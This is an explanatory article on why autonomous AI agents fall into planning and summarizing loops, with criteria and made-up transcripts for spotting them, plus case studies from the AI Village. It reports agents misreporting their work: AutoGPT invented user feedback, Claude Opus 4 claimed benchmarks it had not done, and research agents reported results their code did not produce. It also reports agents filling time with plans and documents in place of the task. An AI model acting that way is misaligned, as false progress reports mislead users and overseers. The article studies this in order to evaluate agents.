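# Planning and summarizing loops in autonomous AI agents

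## How an AI agent works, and why it can produce text without acting

An AI agent is a large language model running in a loop in which it can call tools, receive the results and choose its next step. The model itself only takes in and produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, supplies its instructions and tools, runs the tool calls the model outputs, and manages how much of the history is included in the model's input. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. People use agents to fix bugs, search the web, fill in forms and run long research jobs.

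AI agents sometimes keep producing plans, analyses, notes and reports while the task stays undone. This text is separate from the task state, which is the condition of the things the task is about, such as the code, the database or the order placed. A planning loop is a stretch of a run full of plans or analysis that neither change the task state nor inform any later action. A summarizing loop is the same thing with notes, reports or status updates. Both look like work from the outside, and the design of the agent's operating loop easily allows both.

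### One pass through the loop

Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its coding agent, Claude Code, includes a start-to-finish example in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for a source file called auth.ts. The scaffold sends the model a block of text containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the request. The model first outputs a tool call to run the tests, which is text in a fixed format that the scaffold recognizes. The scaffold runs the command, gets three failures, and appends them to the text. That completes one pass, or turn.

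On the second turn, the model receives everything so far, including the failures, and outputs tool calls to read auth.ts and its test file. On the third, it outputs tool calls to edit auth.ts and then rerun the tests, and all three pass. On the fourth, it writes one sentence reporting the fix and makes no tool call, so the loop ends and the user gets the sentence.

Progress is a checkable change that brings the task state closer to completion, or information that a later such change depends on. Only the edit changed the task state, but the first test run and the two file reads also count as progress because the edit depended on them. Anthropic mentions that a cap of two turns would have stopped this run before the edit. The shortened record would contain a test log, two opened files and no change, even though the run was going well.

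Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle for OpenAI's coding agent, one level further down. The text becomes a sequence of tokens (numbers that stand for words or pieces of words), the model generates new tokens, and these turn back into text that is either a final message or a tool call. After a tool call, the scaffold adds the result to the end of the old prompt and queries the model again. Whatever the model wrote earlier, plans included, therefore comes back to it as input on later passes. (Bolin uses "turn" for the whole stretch from request to final message, where Anthropic counts every model response, so step counts from different agents need some care.)

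### Plans and actions come out of the same generator

Only the format of the output separates thinking from doing in this cycle. Bolin's list of tools includes a shell tool, which runs commands on the user's machine, and update_plan, whose one required argument is a plan. The model calls both in the same way.

A formal version of the point goes back to Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, an early method for mixing reasoning with tool use. At step $t$ an agent has a context $c_t$, everything it has seen and done so far, and picks an action from a set $\mathcal{A}$ that its environment accepts. Yao and colleagues enlarge that set to $\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language. An element $\hat{a}_t$ of $\mathcal{L}$ is a "thought". It has no effect on the environment, so no observation comes back, and all it does is lengthen the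 context:

$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

An action from $\mathcal{A}$ would have returned a new observation, whereas a thought gives the model only its own text as new input. Thoughts can still be valuable because they help the model break a goal into steps, track what is done and handle surprises. But the model can also produce a string of thoughts without receiving any outside information that might contradict them.

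Most current scaffolds limit this bluntly by ending the run or handing it back to the user when a reply contains no tool call. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the company's Copilot command-line agent, describes the scaffold as purely mechanical. If the model requested tools, the scaffold runs them and calls the model again; otherwise it stops and emits an "idle" signal, which means only that processing has ended. A separate "task complete" signal appears if the model explicitly declares the job done, but even that reflects only the model's own judgment. So if a model answers a bug report with a five-step plan and no tool call, the scaffold stops even though the bug hasn't been fixed.

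If the Copilot agent is running without a person present and its loop stops without the completion signal, GitHub's scaffold inserts a message in the user's place that includes the words "If you were planning, stop planning and start implementing." GitHub gives no figures on how often this happens, but it probably added the line because the agent sometimes stops after planning.

A planning loop therefore needs something to keep it going for long. The scaffold may prompt the model again after each text-only reply, as GitHub's does. The model may also write at great length before its first tool call, or keep making tool calls that don't advance the task.

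### Reading, changing the task, and writing text to a file

Tool calls that look alike in a log can do very different things to the task. For the bug-fixing job they sort like this:

| What the call does | Example | Effect on the task state |
|---|---|---|
| Only reads | Opening auth.ts, searching the code for a function name | None, though a later edit may depend on what it finds |
| Changes the task state | Editing auth.ts | Direct, and the tests can check it |
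| Merely writes text to a file | Creating a plan file or a progress log | None, and of use only if a later step draws on it |

Scaffolds classify tool calls more roughly. Anthropic's scaffold can run read-only tools in parallel, but it runs tools that modify state one at a time to avoid conflicts. Its editing tool, file-writing tool and command shell all count as modifying state. This classification is sensible for preventing conflicts but misleading as a measure of progress. A call that creates a plan file counts as modifying state even though it leaves the code as broken as before. So does a shell command that runs the tests, although running tests is mostly a way to get information.

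Judging whether a tool call advanced the task therefore requires knowing which file it touched and what the user wanted, as well as the tool's name. In one of Bolin's examples, the user asks the agent to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file, so writing text to a file is the task itself. In GitHub's example, the user asks how part of a codebase works, so the agent can complete the task by searching and reading files and then answering, without changing anything.

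### Context windows and compaction

All this text accumulates, but a model can process only a limited number of tokens at once. This limit, called its context window, covers both input and output. A single large file or long command output can take up thousands of tokens, according to Anthropic. Bolin points out that an agent might use up the window by making hundreds of tool calls on one request.

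The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces older parts of the context with a summary so that the run can continue. In an early version of Codex, the user typed a command, the model wrote a summary following special instructions, and that summary became the new starting input. Codex now compacts automatically once the token count passes a threshold, and part of the replacement is an encrypted item that a person inspecting the run can't read. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost in compaction, and advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the scaffold resends with every request.

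Summarizing serves a purpose in any long run, because an agent that writes nothing down may lose what it found out an hour ago. A bad summary can cause trouble too, for instance by dropping the task's requirements. Summarizing loops are hard to spot from the style of the notes, since a note that carries a finding across a compaction can look just like one that is never read. Someone judging the run should look at the trajectory, the full record of the model's text, its tool calls and their results. Anthropic's scaffold lets developers archive the full transcript before each compaction.

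### From ReAct to the agents of late 2026

Yao and colleagues tested their mixture of thoughts and actions on PaLM-540B, a Google model, by showing it between one and six worked examples. The model beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and by 10 points on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. When it acted without thinking, it got stuck in one game, repeatedly trying impossible actions because it had missed that a sink held no pepper shaker. Thinking between actions could also lead to loops, and on a question-answering test the model often repeated its previous thoughts and actions without getting out. Yao and colleagues counted these loops as reasoning errors, a broader category that made up 47% of the failures they examined, compared with 16% when the model reasoned without acting.

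Researchers disagree about why ReAct prompting helped. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the gains to how closely the worked examples resembled the test tasks, and finds that interleaving reasoning with actions contributed nothing. Present-day agents still use the interleaved format, but without such examples.

In spring 2023 two programs, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, put OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop with a to-do list, and many people saw endless planning for the first time. A reviewer for Tom's Hardware asked BabyAGI for five Windows tutorials. It listed five, wrote the first, then replaced the list and started again at number one, and it kept going until the reviewer stopped it. AutoGPT produced the three web pages the reviewer wanted after 45 minutes and dozens of steps, but with invented content. On another job it reported that it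 had refined a tutorial in response to user feedback, although there had been no users.

LangChain's *BabyAGI*, a guide to running the program, includes logs that show the mechanism. In one, the objective is a weather report for San Francisco, and the model has no tools. It responds to the task of checking the temperature with "I will check the current temperature in San Francisco", and the program records that sentence as the task's result. In a second run, the model has a search tool, and the first result is a serviceable short weather report. The task list still grows to sixteen numbered items, including graphs and historical comparisons. The agent looks up the past month's average wind speed twice and gets two different answers. For one of the graphs, the recorded result is a sentence naming the graph.

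BabyAGI cycled through three steps (execute a task, create new tasks, reorder the list) until the list was empty or a preset number of rounds had passed. Because new tasks were added after every result, the list was unlikely to empty. The scaffold therefore caused at least part of the endless planning of 2023, but the model contributed too. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) suggests that GPT-4, which had learned mainly by imitating human text, made small mistakes that led it into unfamiliar situations, where it made larger ones. Most people had given up on both programs by the end of 2023.

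From 2024 on, developers put much more effort into training models with outcome rewards, which depend on a checked result, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem or a program that passes its tests. Andrej Karpathy, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, describes this as the major new stage of training in 2025. Developers were already training models on human preferences. In that method, raters compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one people will like, and developers use its scores to train the main model. A reward for text that people like could in principle favour a plan that reads well over a finished task, which is one proposed cause of planning loops.

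Outcome rewards also produced reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) could generate thousands of tokens this way, and the responses of DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) grew longer during training. An agent built on such a model can therefore produce a lot of text within a single turn before it calls any tool. It can run a failing test, for example, or reason about what the test would probably show. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this choice the reasoning-action dilemma, and reports that reasoning models of that time made intricate plans that they often didn't carry out. A reviewer may not see all of this reasoning, since o1's trajectories left it out.

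Cuadron and colleagues ran their agents on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes it as a set of 500 real issues, taken from open-source Python projects and screened for fairness by software developers. The agent gets the issue's text and the code, and must edit the code so that it passes hidden tests. Tests that failed because of the issue must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass. The resolve rate is the share of issues that meet both conditions, so an agent gets no credit for a good plan if it doesn't edit the code.

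GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of these issues in August 2024. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 because scores had come to reflect how much of it models had seen in training. On its suggested replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, the pass rate of leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports, along with an estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken. (Taken together, those figures mean that models passed at least a tenth of the tasks despite a defect in the task, so the 80% is not a clean measure of ability.)

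Even allowing generously for flawed tests, agents have improved enormously since BabyAGI. In late 2026, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A general inability to carry out a list of steps explained a good deal of why agents produced text without acting in 2023, but it explains little now. It is still unclear when and why agents that can do the work fill a run with text about it.

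## Deciding whether an agent is stuck or usefully planning

A useful plan and a useless one can be word for word the same. The difference shows in what the agent does before and after writing it, so a reviewer has to take a stretch of the trajectory and ask three questions about it:

1. Did the task state change?
2. If not, did the agent learn something it did not have?
3. Did any later action use what the agent wrote?

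Three noes over a stretch of steps make a loop. A yes to any of them clears the stretch, though sometimes only provisionally.

### How to answer the three questions

For the question about the task state, an edit doesn't count if the agent reverses it within the same stretch.

Whether an agent is learning matters because many necessary steps don't directly advance the task. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) uses Kirsh and Maglio's 1994 distinction between pragmatic actions, which directly advance a task, and epistemic actions, which uncover information or make it easier to use. Someone solving a Rubik's Cube may turn the whole cube to look at another side. This moves no piece relative to the others, but it makes the next move easier to judge. Running a failing test before an edit similarly provides information without changing the code. Reasoning can't replace this kind of action, because an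 agent that sees only one side of the cube can't deduce the colours on the others.

Plans and notes add no information from outside the agent, so they need a separate test of whether a later action uses them. "Action" here must mean a tool call that changes the task state or fetches new information. Otherwise each new draft of a plan would count as using the previous one, and an agent that only wrote drafts would pass.

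The best evidence that an agent is using what it writes is a specific detail that appears first in its text and then in an action. If an agent writes in its plan that auth.ts compares a time in seconds with one in milliseconds, and its next edit corrects that comparison, the plan probably helped. A plan to "investigate, fix and test" would fit almost any bug, so a later fix is weak evidence that the agent needed the plan.

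Some researchers use definitions close to this test. *LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls a single action redundant if it reveals no new information, causes no task-relevant change and satisfies no precondition for a later step. *DUPLEX* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent repairing code as stagnating when its recent steps produce no new evidence, no better understanding of the fault and no progress towards a validated fix. The paper adds that an agent isn't stagnating merely because the bug is still unfixed.

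A blog post by chunxiaoxx, in *My Agent Spent 4 Cycles Writing Plans. Zero Cycles Executing*, proposes something simpler: ask whether anything outside the agent changed in the last three cycles. The post counts only irreversible external results as progress, such as a published article or a sent message. That catches an agent that only plans, but it also condemns one that is halfway through a necessary investigation, and it rewards publishing an article nobody needed. (A note at the end of the post states that an AI agent generated it, so its account of events is weak evidence.)

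### Four forms of the loop

The short transcripts below are made-up examples. In each, the agent's job is to fix the failing tests for auth.ts.

The simplest form is a turn that ends with a plan:

```
1  run tests   3 failures
2  message     "The expiry check is wrong. I'll fix auth.ts now."
               (no tool call, so the run stops)
3  message     "I'm working on auth.ts and will report back."
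               (after a restart; again no tool call)
```

The test run was useful because it produced the failures. The two messages changed nothing, and no later action used them. The agent also can't keep its promise to report back, since no work continues in the background.

A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, describes a case from January 2026 in the forum post *Agents executing a plan say they will do something then don't*. After the user had the agent write a plan of about twenty steps and pressed Build, it would get to roughly the fifth step, then start sending messages such as "Continuing implementation" and ending its turn. Pressing Build again had the same result. On OpenAI's forum, a developer reports in the thread *Agents yield plans instead of answers* that an agent gave replies beginning "I will now", mostly when a tool had failed or the agent expected one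 that didn't exist.

These are isolated user reports, but the pattern also appears in benchmark runs. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists failure types found in failed runs, including Plan Over Implementation, in which the agent describes its next action or finishes an analysis and the run ends without any version of the required result. If this happens once, the run is just unfinished. It becomes a loop when something restarts the agent and the same thing happens again.

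An agent can also keep running and rewrite its plan without carrying it out:

```
7   update_plan   find expiry check; fix it; rerun tests
8   update_plan   review expiry and refresh logic; fix both; rerun tests
9   thought       "I still haven't made the edit. I need a clearer plan."
10  update_plan   review expiry logic (priority); review refresh logic; ...
```

The agent in chunxiaoxx's post planned without acting for four cycles. In the third, it noted that it had promised to call a particular tool and hadn't, and called this the root of its stagnation. In the fourth, it only planned to call the tool again. So an agent's self-criticism doesn't show that it is about to act. Cuadron and colleagues call a similar pattern "analysis paralysis".

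The wording of the plans isn't a reliable guide either. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) identifies "stagnant reasoning" by how many words consecutive reasoning steps share. One agent flagged this way was still announcing at turn 71 that it was giving up. The same check could easily miss a plan that gets longer and more polished with each version. But rewriting a plan is reasonable if new information has arrived since the last version, such as a test result showing that the refresh logic is broken too.

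Reading and searching without end looks like this:

```
4   search "token"    31 matches
5   open auth.ts      contains the faulty expiry check
6   open session.ts   unrelated to the failures
7   search "expiry"   5 matches, all among the earlier 31
8   open auth.ts      same text as before
9   open session.ts   same text as before
```

Almost any unread file contains something new, so new information should count as learning only if the task still needs it. Ding and colleagues distinguish re-observation, which gathers facts the agent has already observed, from unnecessary search, which continues after the agent has located its target. The scaffold in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) treats rereading the same material without making an edit as a sign of stalled work. If nothing interrupts this reading, it can fill the context window. In an audit in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*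 (2026), 14 of the 18 failed runs by small open models ended that way or in a loop of identical calls.

Finally, an agent can drift into writing documents about the work:

```
12  create AUTH_ANALYSIS.md   causes of the three failures
13  create PROGRESS.md        "Phase 1 complete"
14  edit   PROGRESS.md        adds a summary table
15  create NEXT_STEPS.md      "Fix the expiry check in auth.ts"
```

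All four calls succeeded, but auth.ts is unchanged. The analysis might have been worth writing if the next step were the edit described in NEXT_STEPS.md, but the summary table would not have been. The order of events is a useful clue. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) finds that documentation changes follow code changes where the order is visible, so a progress report on a fix that doesn't exist yet deserves a closer look.

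Leftover files alone are weak evidence that an agent was stuck. Deng and colleagues found debugging scripts, generated files or other clutter in 162 of 202 patches from failed runs of one agent, but a debugging script may well have helped the agent find the bug.

### Similar failures

An agent that retries one failing action will often get a no on all three questions too, so the reviewer also has to check whether the stretch contains attempts at the task or text about it. Deng and colleagues found repeated edits, commands or tests in 211 of one agent's 223 failed runs, including one with 99 repetitions in which it kept trying to repair the same formatting. Telling such an agent to stop planning and act would be useless, because it's already acting and needs to try something different.

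Repeated actions and repeated reasoning can occur separately. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, one model made an identical call at least three turns in a row in 12.4% of samples, but didn't tend to repeat its reasoning. Another model repeated calls this way in 28.9% of samples, which the evaluators attributed to repeated thoughts. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) classes both repeated actions and repeated intentions as "step loops", so a count of step loops doesn't show which problem an agent has.

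Some retries are also useful. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as a repeated tool call that returns the same observation, so rerunning a test that fails in a new way after each edit doesn't count. The instructions for a monitoring model in *TokenEconomizer* (2026) likewise list changing failures, a narrowing problem and new hypotheses as progress.

False claims of completion are easier to distinguish from planning loops, because the agent reports that the work is finished rather than still to come. Shi and colleagues use this difference to classify runs that produced nothing. They label a run Silent Deliverable if the agent treats the task as done, and Plan Over Implementation if it stops partway through a plan.

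Skipped work is a separate problem. *AgentRx* (2026) has a failure category for agents that ignore directives or leave out required steps despite having enough information. An agent that edits auth.ts but never reruns the tests the user asked for has still changed the task state, so it will pass the three questions. Only a comparison with the user's request will show that the test run is missing.

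A hasty reviewer can do the most harm when an agent stops to ask the user, because treating every stop as a failure to act would encourage agents to keep working on problems they can't solve alone. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put faults into the working environments of coding agents and marked the step at which each agent had enough evidence to identify the problem. In one run, the source folder was read-only. Within five steps, the agent had seen its edit refused, checked who owned the file and failed to change the permissions. Only a person could help, but the agent continued until its budget ran out. Across eight models, agents collected sufficient evidence in 98.6% of runs that needed outside help, yet about a third of runs still used all 80 steps.

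Agents can also ask too early. Chen and colleagues consider a handover premature if a retry would have cleared the error. In an example from *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), a task calls for an HTML report, but the agent asks whether the user wants to export one instead of calling the tool. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents, accepts questions that request required identification, clarify an ambiguous request, or confirm an error-prone value such as a date. A sensible rule is that a question is legitimate if the answer would change what the agent does next and only the user can supply it. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, one agent pauses to offer the user a choice of workflows, which seems to meet both conditions.

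### Hard cases

Some tasks consist of producing text. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, gave agents 100 scientific research tasks, each of which ended when the agent submitted a report or ran out of budget. The report is part of the task state, so writing it counts as progress. But Fei and colleagues also found that many failures can't be seen in the report, for instance when the agent reports a result that its own code doesn't produce. A reviewer should ask whether a stretch of the agent's work added a finding, a source or a correction that the underlying work supports. Rewording the introduction for the fifth time changes the file but doesn't bring the report closer to completion. An agent that writes three research plans in a row without running a search or experiment between them is still in a planning loop.

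If the user asked for a plan, finishing a draft of it changes the task state. Once the user tells the agent to carry out the plan, drafting no longer counts as progress. The Cursor user's agent had done its job when it delivered the plan, and the trouble started after the user pressed Build. A reviewer therefore needs to know both the original instruction and the latest one.

An agent that reads twenty files before making a correct one-line fix is planning usefully if it is learning from the files and the fix depends on what it finds, even though the reads would alarm anyone watching for edits. Long stretches of reading are common in successful runs too. Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, searched 2,500 runs for sequences of at least ten reads or searches with no edit or test in between. Such sequences appeared in 41% of the runs that resolved the issue and 56%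 of those that didn't. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) reports that agents that gather context before editing succeed more often.

It would also be wrong to count as useful only the reads that led directly to the edited line. Shu and colleagues define a stricter pattern, "fruitless exploration", in which the agent reads at least five files and at least four of them play no part in any later implementation step. It occurs in 38% of resolved runs. Some of that reading was probably wasted, but some must have ruled out places where the bug might have been, which the final edit doesn't show. Ding and colleagues avoid this problem by judging each action only on what the agent knew beforehand, so exploring an unchecked place doesn't count as redundant just because a shorter route turns out to have existed.

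Notes written just before compaction fail the first two questions by design. The compaction instructions in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), for example, tell the model to respond with text only and make no tool calls. Whether the notes were useful depends on what the agent does next. If it goes straight to the edit they identify, they were useful. If it reopens the same six files to rediscover the cause, they probably left something out. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* confirms that coding agents do open notes they wrote themselves, but an agent can open notes without using them.

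Waiting for approval of an irreversible step isn't a loop, however long it takes. Suppose an agent asks the user to confirm a command that would delete old customer records. Nothing should change until the user answers. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) gives a robot one tool for asking permission and waiting, and another for telling the user something without waiting. The agent is looping if it fills the wait with a series of status updates, or if it asks again after the user has agreed.

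### Where the test gives no clear answer

The main difficulty is timing, because while a run is still going, the agent often hasn't yet acted on its plan. A design document that the agent hasn't used for thirty steps may be useless, or it may guide everything the agent does from the thirty-first step onwards.

Early behaviour is a poor guide to how a run will end. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 147,002 runs by coding agents and trained several kinds of monitor to predict success from the opening part of a run. Given the first 20,000 tokens of a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, the monitors ranked the successful one higher only about half the time, no better than chance. In the largest set of runs, 87.5% had already run a test by that point and about a third had made an edit, so the monitors' input included more than plans. The study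 tested automatic prediction of final success. A person who knows the code may do better, and spotting a loop that has already lasted fifty steps is easier than predicting success. Still, the result is a good reason not to judge a run a failure because it starts slowly.

An agent that learns something new may still be stuck, because it may never act on what it learned. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) cites a finding by Engländer and colleagues that agents come across useful information and often don't use it. In 21 of the 100 failed runs audited in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, the agent's own check displayed the violated requirement, yet no edit followed over four submissions. The step that ran the check rightly passes the test for learning, but the steps after it need to be judged separately because the agent can't learn the same fact twice.

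Even after a run is over, it can be hard to tell whether the agent used a plan or note. The agent might have made the same edit without the plan, and a reviewer with one trajectory can't rerun it to find out. When it's unclear whether a stretch of planning was useful, a reviewer can write down which action the plan or note should lead to, then look for that action in the steps that follow. For the plan to fix the expiry check, that action is an edit to auth.ts.

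## What agents did when left running for weeks

An agent that has changed nothing after fifty steps may need more time. Agents have weeks to work in the AI Village, which the research initiative AI Digest has run since April 2025. Anyone can read the agents' chat, reasoning and memory files, so an outsider can check what happened to a plan.

In their review of 2025, the AI Village organizers report that they gave 16 goals to 19 models between April and December. Each agent had its own Linux computer, internet access, a Google workspace for email and documents, and a group chat shared with the other agents. The goals included raising money for charity, selling merchandise and playing a chess tournament, and each took 20 to 80 hours of running time. At first the agents ran for two hours every weekday. By the end of the year, 11 agents were running for four hours a day. *What To Expect When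 You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an account by Kozobarich, an outside observer, reports that the project grew to 27 agents and eight hours a day in 2026.

Kozobarich also describes the loop, in which the scaffold starts a session by giving the agent a prompt with its current goal, recent chat and its memory file. The agent then takes one action at a time, such as a click or a chat message. After 40 actions, it has to choose what to add to the memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarizes it and continues from the summary. An agent can carry the same memory through months of different goals.

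Unlike fixing a bug, most of the goals come with no test that an agent can run to find out whether it has finished. The day also ends at a fixed hour, whether or not there is work left, while most coding scaffolds let the model end the run. AI Digest's *GPT-5*, a profile of one agent, reproduces a memory file from November 2026 that contains the line "Keep working until EOD" (end of day).

In 2025 the agents raised about $2,000 for charity, brought 23 people to a live event in a San Francisco park, and made $200 selling merchandise.

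### Documents in place of the goal

The agents' trouble with documents began during their first goal, the charity fundraiser, when they tended to write coordination documents instead of raising money, according to AI Digest's timeline. In May 2025, during a break between goals, an organizer told them that whenever he looked in, at least three of the four were writing Google Docs, and were usually stuck trying to share or open them. He asked them to use their memory instead. According to AI Digest's *Holiday*, the agents saved this instruction and marked it as never to be deleted.

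In July, the agents had to design a benchmark for open-ended work and then take it. They spent two weeks on documentation before the organizers told them to run the tests. In September, they had to hold debates in the group chat, but they soon started preparing in Google Docs, and an organizer told them to stop. They completed 10 debates, but AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges* says they spent the last two days of the week on trackers and memos about supposed software bugs. The organizer had already warned them that nearly all such bugs were their own misclicks. When the agents tested the supposed bugs, they could not reproduce 48% of them.

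The agents' next goal was to run an experiment on human subjects. After two weeks they had 39 of the 126 responses they needed, and discovered that they had never built the conditions they meant to compare.

(Claude models wrote the narration on AI Digest's timeline and profile pages, which carry a warning about inaccuracies. The warning is deserved. The timeline has the agent Claude Opus 4 racing through more than 50 benchmarks in July, whereas the organizers' review explains that it claimed more than 50 and had done only a fraction. The messages that these pages quote are better evidence than the story around them.)

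In October the organizers let each agent choose its own goal for a week, as long as it didn't make documents or spreadsheets or track supposed bugs. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) includes the full text of the organizers' message to the agents. The ban had some effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made six pieces of generative art that week, and OpenAI's o3 tried to build a bot that posts NASA's astronomy picture of the day. But by the third day Claude Opus 4.1 was writing a framework for AI governance, and it then wrote a retrospective on the Village's first 190 days.

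Four of the seven agents present in September had joined after the organizer gave the instruction in May. They may never have seen it, so the agents did not necessarily ignore it all three times.

The organizers single out o3 and GPT-5 for neglecting their goals in favour of spreadsheets "for weeks on end". In August, when the goal was to complete as many games as possible, o3 spent the week looking for a spreadsheet. AI Digest's *o3* describes dozens of sessions in which the agent scrolled through a spreadsheet's version history, which kept jumping back, and posted recaps of its progress. Nobody had given o3 this task. The recaps are a kind of summarizing loop, while the scrolling is closer to retrying a failed action.

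### Announcing that one is waiting

During a week in which the agents were supposed to help one another with recurring problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro posted the same message 11 times in 17 minutes, saying it was waiting for GPT-5. AI Digest's *Give each other therapy* records that this ended when Claude Opus 4.1 asked what simple thing Gemini could do instead of waiting, and Gemini replied that it had been stuck in a loop.

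Over the following days, Gemini stayed silent for more than 100 minutes, then for more than 175. The page presents this as the week's greatest success. The silence gave the other agents less to read, but Gemini may still have been waiting without saying so. It also occasionally went back to announcing that it was waiting silently.

Agents built on newer models do this too. Claude Opus 4.5, which joined in November 2025, would promise to stay silent and break the promise a minute later. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5* reports hundreds of its "I'll wait quietly" messages. The model has to output something at every turn, which probably makes staying silent harder. Kozobarich quotes Claude Opus 4.6 as saying that "the path of least resistance is to keep posting."

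During the therapy week, the agents were also quick to turn a problem into a document. Within minutes of receiving the goal, they had planned a "Mutual-Aid Playbook" on how to get unstuck. Several edited it at once and corrupted it, and they repeatedly lost and restored it until an organizer steered them back to the chat.

### Records that no agent went back to

Kozobarich finds that the Village's agents rarely use the records they keep. They write onboarding guides but don't point new agents to them, compile lessons and then relearn them, and build histories that nobody reads. The agents can now search the Village's history, but this has made little difference. Kozobarich gives no count of unused records, so the finding is a careful observer's impression.

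Over two days in February 2026, the newly arrived Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 52 essays, most of them about how groups of AI agents fail. In the thirtieth, it argued that the AI Village needed a synthesis more than another essay. It wrote the synthesis, then 22 more essays. According to AI Digest, more than a dozen agents spent most of the next working day expanding a log of Village events from 276 entries to 487. Their coordination was impressive, since they were all adding to a single file at the same time.

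Kozobarich says agents produce so much of this because each step makes sense locally. In August 2025 the agents were brainstorming what they might do with a tool for asking humans to carry out physical tasks, and one suggested a scavenger hunt. The hunt needed locations, the locations needed metadata, the metadata needed a dashboard, and human submissions needed a fallback in case the form failed. Within five minutes the plan included time capsules buried around the world and activities in 24 time zones, and o3 had started on a flowchart. None of the agents asked whether the hunt still needed these additions.

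The political scientist Andy Hall saw something similar when he asked agents to write a constitution and use it to make policy recommendations, in an experiment also described by Kozobarich. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than policy, although they had incentives to produce policy. In one draft, the agents warned against getting bogged down in process, but the problem continued, as it did for the agent that accurately described its own problem and still kept planning to call a tool.

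### Newer models, newer busywork

The organizers saw agents improve during 2025. Early in the year, agents often got stuck or distracted within minutes or hours. By late 2025, they stayed on task longer, though they often became less effective after finishing the most obvious tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 15 chess matches, while the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 8. The organizers report that GPT-5.2 has not shown o3's habit of abandoning its goal to work on spreadsheets. But OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only in December 2025, so a review of that year covers at most a few weeks of its behaviour.

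In spring 2026 the organizers repeated the fundraiser with newer models and raised $510. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the lower total mainly to a smaller audience, since viewers had been the main donors the year before. GPT-5.4 did not loop as GPT-4.1 had in 2025, but it kept busy by repeatedly searching the Village's history to monitor events. Claude Opus agents joined a small blogging platform for AI agents and posted 187,270 of its 187,460 comments.

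Kozobarich adds that the agents put more effort into proving that the campaign was trustworthy than into reaching donors. But they weren't allowed to contact strangers, which was the most obvious way to raise money. Some of what looks like avoidance may have happened because the agents were barred from more useful actions.

One week in June 2026 allows a rough comparison between two groups of agents with different goals. The organizers told one group to organize a real event and the other to "Surprise each other!" The first group planned a showcase in San Francisco with an experienced human organizer, who rented the venue and ran the errands, and 15 people came. The second group produced 253 web pages, many of them documenting the first group's event minute by minute. DeepSeek-V3.2 posted monitoring updates about every two minutes until an automated message told it to do something productive.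 AI Digest reports that it paused for eight minutes and then resumed the updates. The two groups ran on different models, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the goals alone. But the first group had a date, a venue and a person waiting for answers, while almost any web page could satisfy the second group's instruction.

Between July and November 2026, many agents worked for months on individual goals. The table draws on the profile of GPT-5 and AI Digest's profiles *GPT-5.4*, *GPT-5.5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*.

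| Agent | Goal | What filled much of the time | What came of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Surprise and prank the others harmlessly | Hundreds of checks on whether pages were online; certificates for chapters of another agent's novels | Riddles and games that other agents played; the big surprises stayed offline for weeks |
| GPT-5.4 | Get its art hung in people's homes | Hundreds of near-identical status updates; edits to pages nobody had visited | Three confirmed placements |
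| GPT-5.5 | Get daily users for something it built | More than 300 versions of a puzzle site; repeated snapshots of its metrics | Daily users mostly in single digits |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Write an AI safety paper and maximize its citations | 25 released versions; five weeks of a daily metrics routine | 485 views and no citations after ten weeks |

In 2025, the agents' busywork included writing about bugs and a contact list that didn't exist. Later agents mostly wrote true things, with checksums attached, about unimportant matters. GPT-5.4 refused to count a picture as hung when there was only a plan to hang it, and GPT-5.5 excluded its own test visits from its user numbers. The profile of GPT-5.5 describes its weakness as "treating rigor as the product". This kind of busywork is harder for someone judging a run to spot, because checking a report's facts doesn't show whether anyone needed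 it.

The organizers also showed GPT-5.5 that 57% of its actions had been pauses. It replied that this was "higher than I should defend". Pausing is different from planning or reporting, and it may be the right choice when there is nothing to do. Reddit, Hacker News and the games site itch.io had blocked the agent, and its requests for human playtesters went unanswered for weeks. It could have looked for alternatives, but it also had few useful actions available.

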